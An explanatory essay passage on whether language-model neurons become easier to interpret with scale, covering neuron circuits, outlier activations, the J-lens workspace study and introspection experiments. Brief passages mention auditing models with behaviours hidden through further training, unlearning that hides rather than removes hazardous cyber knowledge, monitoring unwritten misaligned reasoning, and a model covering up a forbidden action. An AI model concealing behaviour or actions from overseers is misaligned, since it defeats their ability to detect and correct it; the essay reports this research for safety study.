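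To test whether larger models have more features, researchers could train SAEs on every size of a family like Pythia, whose models share the same training data. For each model, they would need to try several dictionary sizes and values of $k$, and train each SAE from several seeds. They could then count only the latents that reappear across seeds, treating latents that cover parts of one curve as a single feature and excluding those that also appear in a copy of the model with random weights. If that count kept rising with model size even after larger dictionaries stopped adding to it, it would be much stronger evidence than the falling reconstruction error.

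## Whether neurons become easier to read as models grow

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they expect a model's own neurons to be too hard to interpret. If they are wrong, they could study the neurons directly and avoid the autoencoders' problems, such as lost performance, split latents and dictionaries that change with the random seed. *Zoom In*, which Nick Cammarata co-wrote in 2020, helped create this expectation. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the expectation was a mistake.

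### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The case against reading individual neurons began with an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and with a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in dog neurons. *Zoom In* explained this as superposition. Experiments on toy models later showed that superposition is possible, but they couldn't show that it happens in InceptionV1. Cammarata writes that the car circuit was the only such example the team published and the only one he ever saw.

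Ratings of language-model neurons then made neurons look even harder to read. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14, which according to Cammarata meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work and published the results in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of other text. The explanation's score depended on how well these predictions correlated with the real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by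 the team's most generous measure. Scores got worse as the models being explained got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

That trend is discouraging, but a low score can result from a limitation of the tool. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often activated when the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. If larger models have more neurons that predict the next word, a tool like this will give those neurons lower scores even if a person could describe them easily.

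### What people could read in vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit of a network. Participants saw some images that strongly activated the unit and some that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models.

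Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the nine models was more interpretable than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and some of the newest designs were less interpretable. Olah saw interpretability rise between AlexNet and InceptionV1. On his curve, it should have kept rising as image models became more accurate, at least until they neared human ability, but it apparently didn't.

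The nine models differed in architecture as well as size, so some other difference could have cancelled out a benefit from size. The test also allows polysemantic neurons to score well. If the example images for a unit include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly pick a new picture of either without knowing why the unit responds to both.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now explains the early examples without superposition. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain. If the car circuit used superposition, some later neuron would have to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says no neuron does this, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition.

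Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made the neurons seem harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network with the kind of architectural improvements that later designers adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

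He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If this is right, a shortage of neurons makes a network's concepts less detailed but doesn't make it combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. That contradicts Olah's explanation for the dip in his curve.

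Cammarata reports that newer design choices make networks more interpretable, but in experiments with human participants, Zimmermann's team found newer networks no easier to understand than InceptionV1. The difference might come from the choice of neurons, since Cammarata's most striking figure covers only the last layer. It might also come from the standard, because Cammarata judged whether a neuron made sense, while the participants only had to predict its response. Running the same human test on the old and new versions of InceptionV1 would help resolve the disagreement.

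### How a neuron can grow several meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something closely related as well, and then extends from that to something else. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

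Superposition and recursive generalization predict different patterns. Under superposition, a network that lacks room puts two features together because they seldom interfere, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning is related to an earlier one. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they had come to respond to neighbouring concepts.

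The risk is that people can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things. In the 2021 experiment on BERT, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences selected using random directions. Snapshots from training allow a stricter test, because the proposed links have to appear in the right order. Researchers could also ask people to explain invented histories that join the early meaning of one neuron to the late meaning of another. If people found these as convincing as the real histories, the real ones would be weak evidence.

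### What Cammarata counted in Qwen3-32B

The essay's best-known figure is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the incoming vector $h$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

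The first factor acts as a gate. If $g^\top h$ is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when $u^\top h$ is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If $g^\top h$ is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, and the neuron has little effect in either case. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions, and they can occur on different kinds of input.

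Counting poles makes a model look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron with one clear meaning at each pole counts as two clean poles, but someone who ignored the sign of its activation would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Treating the poles separately is still reasonable, because they have opposite effects on the model. The issue hardly arises in older models such as GPT-2, because their neurons' activations barely go below zero.

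Another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles, of which 65,000 to 130,000 would be unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and whether that is one job or several is partly a matter of definition.

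These figures don't show that neurons became easier to read because models grew, since the architecture, training, tools and standard for success also changed between the one-layer transformer of 2023 and Qwen3-32B. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. This is some evidence that neurons don't become much harder to read as models grow. In his controlled comparison, on InceptionV1, size had little effect on legibility.

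### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons can have clear meanings and still be a poor unit for explaining behaviour, if explaining each behaviour takes tens of thousands of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons had suggested that circuits built from SAE latents were much smaller than circuits built from neurons.

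The problem was that the earlier studies compared latents with individual numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, and each of those numbers mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The neurons are a more natural unit of comparison because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Using neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether it matched verbs to subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". To find the important neurons, they paired each sentence with one whose subject had a different number, and estimated each neuron's effect as

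$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, and $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. The researchers computed the derivative in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones. This takes one backward pass, whereas the older method took ten in their setup and gave noisier estimates.

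They then checked the chosen neurons on the original model with two ablations. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average value. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, so a good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0. Suppose the model prefers the right verb by 4 logits, and this preference falls to 0 when all neurons are set to their averages. A circuit that keeps a preference of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95, and if ablating the circuit leaves a preference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

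A circuit of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, which made neuron circuits as sparse as SAE circuits. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. In a second task, the model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. Arora's team found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as identifying the state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

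The circuit is small partly because of how the test is set up. The model only has to choose between two forms of one verb, and the other neurons keep their average values instead of being removed. So the 200 neurons account for the difference between singular and plural, while the rest of the network still supplies what the sentences have in common.

Neurons could be sparse and readable even if superposition exists elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. This fits the theoretical result that storing many features takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. If Linsefors is right, we can infer little about whether neurons are readable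 from overlap in the residual stream, such as Liu and colleagues found in the matrix that produces token predictions.

### Judging a neuron by its output

Most of the early ratings were based only on what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name.

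Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron responds to text about both password cracking and the Bible, but it contributes only one concept to the output. Knowing that concept is enough to explain why a model said "John", but someone using the neuron to detect talk of password cracking would also get false positives on Bible passages.

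They also tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that layers seem to represent things differently, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. But neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore read how the model recalls the fact, but removing one neuron at a time might have no visible effect.

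### How many neurons a model needs for each token

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts (groups of neurons) that the router picks for a token contain 4,096 neurons. When the team kept the 320 most active and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

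Tigges and colleagues found that neurons had most of their effect when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. They also traced which other neurons drove each neuron and which ones used its output, then grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. Research agents could describe neurons well enough to predict when they would fire.

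A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, we would expect the same rise from training the model with about 56% of the compute. The neurons the team removed were individually weak, but together they contributed some of what the model had learned.

All of these sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons each model had to keep for loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

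The share fell with size in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5% in the 27-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was sparser. But the larger model also has 36 times as many neurons:

$$0.379 \times 36{,}900 \approx 14{,}000 \qquad\qquad 0.215 \times 1{,}333{,}000 \approx 286{,}000$$

The number of neurons the model needs for each token therefore rose about 20-fold. Some of this rise is due to depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. But the average number per layer also rose sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600.

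The other dense families showed smaller increases, partly because their models covered a narrower range of sizes. To adjust for this, the last column shows the average increase per doubling in parameter count, calculated from the models' nominal sizes.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
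| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The number of neurons a model had to keep grew more slowly than the models did, but it grew in every family. Allowing every model the same percentage rise in loss may understate this growth. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss down to zero. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, and a small model reaches 3.0 and a large one 2.0. A 2.9% rise in loss is then 7% of the small model's distance from the minimum, but 19% of the large model's. Limiting the large model to 7% as well would require keeping more of its neurons.

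The figure of 286,000 neurons comes from keeping those with the strongest activations, which aren't always the ones that matter most. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output, as Arora's team did, might preserve the same performance with fewer. The figure is much larger than Arora's 200 mainly because those neurons have to support everything the model predicts about ordinary text, not just a choice between two verbs.

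inneratom-ai also found that the original result depended on what Tigges and colleagues had left out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the team had not removed any of its neurons. Counting them raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the 2.9% limit.

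In mixture-of-experts models, single neurons may seem clear partly because the router limits which tokens they receive. A neuron that only receives tokens from legal documents will look like a specialist in law, however it would have responded to other text. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

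*LLMs are not already clean* measured how many neurons a model needs, but not whether people can describe them. So despite its title, it doesn't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. The group plans a separate labelling study to test whether people can describe the neurons.

### Readable parts and a readable whole

A larger model can be harder to understand even if its neurons are just as easy to describe. Suppose 3% of the neurons a model needs for one token are unexplained, whatever the model's size. The smallest Gemma 3 model would then have about 420 unexplained neurons for that token, and the largest about 8,600. Working out how the explained neurons fit together would also take longer, because 20 times as many neurons make about 400 times as many pairs that could interact, although most pairs probably don't.

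Labels for individual neurons don't necessarily show how the neurons work together, even on a simple task. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found readable rules for Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons, but these rules didn't explain well why the model got some sums wrong.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports similar objections to Cammarata's essay from several researchers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure is better read as a judgement than a measurement, since there is no agreed way to count how much of a model someone understands. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the toy network that adds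 on a circle, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis even when each one is readable. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit should accurately account for a model's internal activity and keep a clear meaning across different texts. In tests on Gemma and Llama models, neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements.

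The choice of text also affects how far a description can be trusted. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations and tell people more than they could learn by reading the prompt. The post suggests trying neuron descriptions on strings of random words, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description written from ordinary web text could be accurate on such text but fail on the inputs that worry safety researchers.

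There is some evidence that readable neurons help with harder questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in open models through further training. They also used neurons to study models that were supposed to have forgotten hazardous cybersecurity information, and concluded that most of the methods they tested had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind likewise found that SAE latents did worse than linear probes.

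These successes are still far from a full account of a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs such help now, so the change isn't evidence that neurons are unreadable. But explaining what a model was "thinking" when it covered up a forbidden action may require a description at a higher level than the neuron.

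Descriptions of neurons may also be hard to reuse. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, fewer than one neuron in 20 had a close counterpart in a copy trained from a different random start. If newer models are similar, researchers will have to describe the neurons again for each model they train from scratch, and larger models will have more neurons to describe. But Shone and Dunlap found that further training of the same model reuses what neurons learned in pretraining, so descriptions of a base model's neurons could still help people who study the versions built on it.

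## Findings that appear only in large models

Researchers have found phenomena in large models that they would have missed by studying only small ones, though size isn't necessarily the cause. The best-studied case is a set of unusually large activations, which researchers first linked to model size and later found to depend heavily on training choices.

### Outlier activations

Engineers often shrink a language model by quantizing it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit method rescales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds each one:

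$$x_{\text{8-bit}} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max |x|}\right)$$

Suppose the list contains 0.5, 0.3 and −1.2. The method stores them as 53, 32 and −127, which convert back to almost exactly the original values. If the list also contains 60, the first three become 1, 1 and −3, which erases the difference between 0.5 and 0.3.

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that outlier activations ruin simple quantization in larger models. The study covered ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, and counted a dimension of the activation vector as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. Between the models with 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%.

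In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, all the outliers fell in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero made perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 7 to 11 times as high, whereas zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

The same study contained evidence against interpreting the jump as a new structure that appears at a particular size. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of parameter count, the increase was smooth, and they concluded that size was only one of several factors. The jump also coincided with a change of developer, because the 6-billion-parameter model was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model came from Meta.

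Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested the role of training directly. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training settings, then measured how much accuracy each model lost when quantized. Accuracy fell by 0.09% with strong weight decay and by 1.36% with weak weight decay. Models trained in a 16-bit number format with a narrower range also lost more accuracy. The team then used the best settings to train a 52-billion-parameter model. Quantization reduced its accuracy by 0.01% on three tasks where Meta's OPT-66B had lost about 42%.

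This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't make a model fragile, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in OPT. The losses that Ahmadian and colleagues report for their less favourable settings are under 2%, and none of their variants had outliers by Dettmers's threshold of 6, so something else in OPT's design or training probably contributed.

Architecture may help explain why some models have large outlier features. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a modified transformer with 7 billion parameters that reached the same loss as a standard one but had far smaller outliers, so capability alone doesn't produce large outliers. The length of training may also matter. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers grew with the amount of pretraining across three image models of identical architecture, though their training also differed in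 other ways. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) reports that the 35-billion-parameter Command-R quantized without trouble, and warns that lessons from OPT may not apply to newer models.

Outliers can also mislead interpretability researchers. A dimension with values 20 times as large as the others would dominate a similarity score such as CKA, and a researcher who has worked only on models without outliers might not think to check for them.

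### How the J-lens works

Anthropic's researchers have more recently described a structure that they found by studying large models first. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of human mental activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning, while most of what the brain does stays out of reach. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that Claude models also have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with. The researchers found it with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later:

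1. Nudge the residual stream at one layer and one token position by a tiny amount.
2. Measure how the final layer's residual stream changes at that position and at every later one.
3. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer.
4. Multiply an activation by its layer's matrix, then use the model's own output step to give every token a score.

In symbols,

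$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. A nudge may have an odd effect in a single prompt, and averaging keeps the effect it has in general. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the output step directly to a middle layer. That assumes that every layer uses the same directions, which is a poor approximation early in the model.

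For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model uses this information, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the spider and ant directions. For example, coordinates of 5 for spider and 1 for ant would become 1 and 5, with the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

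### What the workspace tests found

The team worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, like the spider question, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus. Haiku is the smallest of the three models, but the gap is eight questions and could be due to chance.

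The team also built directions for the middle steps without using the lens, to test whether a direction that encodes "spider" works equally well wherever it comes from. They split each direction into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of answers, and 6% when the researchers also stopped that swap from altering the J-lens part. This is good evidence that the lens picks out directions with a special role in this kind of reasoning.

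Other processing seems to bypass them. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

Some results could only come from a capable model. Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its token ranking in successively later layers. A model that can't do this calculation in one pass may have no such sequence, whatever its parameter count.

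The lens can name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers.

### The J-lens on open models

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to review the work and shared an early draft with him. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Several of the effects were weaker or less clean:

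| Test | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the concept a model is about to name | Reliably raises the new concept's rank | Weak but positive effect |
| Grouping layers by similarity | Three blocks | Four or five overlapping bands |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Works often, with imperfect control | Moderate success |
| Swapping an unstated middle step | Changes the answer in 54–70% of cases | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself works better |
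| Planned rhymes and steps in arithmetic | Visible in the lens | Failed to replicate |

The result for the middle step matters most because it helps show whether the model reasons in steps. If "France" and "Paris" have similar directions, swapping France for China may change the capital only because it moves the activation towards "Beijing". In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that experimenter error or weaker abilities may explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

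The lens also works on much smaller models. Another replication, which listed six headline findings, reproduced five of them in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most clearly in the largest. Anthropic discovered this structure in frontier models, but at least part of it also exists in smaller ones. Someone working on a 2-billion-parameter model could have found that part earlier with the right tool.

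An open model can reveal things that Claude doesn't. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made Qwen more likely to miss a pun or fail to continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model's vocabulary affects what the lens can show. Outsiders can now run many more such tests because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers the lens for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent extend the measurements to several of them.

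### Introspective awareness

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), Lindsey tested whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. Lindsey added a direction for a concept to the residual stream, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something, named the right concept, stayed coherent, and did all this before its own words could reveal the concept. Without the last condition, if the injection made the model write about lightning, the model could read its own text and report "lightning".

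Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Other Claude models did worse. Versions that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful did worse still, and base models scored no better than zero.

An independent researcher tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials. The model also never claimed to detect a thought in 80 trials without an injection. It wrote coherently under weak injections but didn't name the concept, while strong injections made it name the concept in nonsensical text, such as "caps" over and over. Trying other layers and a finer range of strengths didn't help.

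The 400 failures are spread across many settings, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt wording, and Opus reached 20% only at its best setting. If Llama's true success rate at one combination was 20%, the chance of no successes in 20 trials would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, but at a true rate of 5% it would be 36%. The replication is therefore good evidence that Llama doesn't match Opus on these concepts at these settings, but it doesn't rule out a weaker ability.

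The experiment also used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and its injection code differed from Anthropic's. To afford the experiment, the researcher ran Llama with 8-bit numbers, which may have disturbed the model's activations.

Tests with looser standards have found partial signs of the ability in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the injected concept. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, vgel and colleagues (2026) found a signal of the injection that peaked around layer 60 and then dropped sharply before the output. A model may therefore detect an injected concept but fail to report it.

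### Scale, post-training or one developer's models

Scale could explain why the Opus models did best, since they are the largest in their generations. Llama's failure is evidence that introspection doesn't reliably appear by 405 billion parameters. But the ability might still depend on scale if Opus is much larger than Llama, which can't be checked because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus.

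Post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, has better support because Lindsey compared models before and after it. The workspace paper found a similar difference. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the post-trained model was still processing the message, but "pain" and "feels" in the base model. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, interpret results like this to mean that post-training adds self-monitoring to a workspace the base model already has. But Llama 3.1 405B Instruct has also had post-training, so not every kind is enough.

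The researcher who tested Llama tentatively favours the explanation that Anthropic's character training makes Claude able to introspect. Macar and colleagues (2026) found features that carry evidence of an injection and others that act as gates, stopping the model from reporting it. Suppressing the gates improved detection. One possible mechanism is that most post-training strengthens such gates while Anthropic's weakens them, so Claude reports injections that other models detect but do not report. Nobody has yet shown that Llama has these gates, and an effect found only in Claude could equally come from its architecture or pretraining data.

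The pattern may also extend beyond introspection. A commenter in an online discussion wrote that several recent methods seem to give much nicer results on large models such as Claude than on Qwen 27B or Llama 70B. The examples were the J-lens, natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in words and try to rebuild them from the description) and introspection adapters. This would fit the rising part of Olah's curve, but it is one person's impression, with no measurements. Researchers who develop a method on Claude also tune it to Claude, which could make other models look messier than they are.

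### Why a failed replication rarely isolates size

Computing a J-lens or injecting a concept requires a model's weights or activations, which Anthropic doesn't release for Claude, so outside researchers have to use an open model. If a result found in Claude doesn't appear in the open model, the reason could be a difference in size, architecture, data, post-training or numerical precision, or a mistake in their code, which they can't compare with the original.

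A successful replication is easier to interpret than a failed one. Finding J-lens effects in Qwen shows that they aren't peculiar to Claude, even though the two models differ in many ways. We can learn much less from the failures on rhymes and arithmetic. Comparing Haiku, Sonnet and Opus keeps the developer the same, but outsiders don't know how those models differ apart from size.

A controlled test of introspection would follow Ahmadian's example by training models of several sizes with the same architecture, tokenizer, data, number format and post-training. Researchers would then inject the same concepts into each model, try the same number of layers and injection strengths, and count false alarms in trials without an injection.

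Even then, the larger models would probably be more capable as well as larger. To separate size from capability, researchers could stop a large model's pretraining when its loss matched that of a fully trained small model, then give both the same post-training. If the large model still introspected better, capability as measured by loss couldn't fully explain the difference. Researchers could test the remaining explanations by giving one base model several kinds of post-training.

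Cost is the main obstacle. Ahmadian and colleagues needed about 9,000 core-hours to train a 6-billion-parameter model for one comparison, but nearly a million for one 52-billion-parameter model. They saved money by comparing settings early in training, when the differences in quantization had already appeared. But introspection may appear only late in training or only in much larger models, and then few organisations besides the frontier developers could afford the test.
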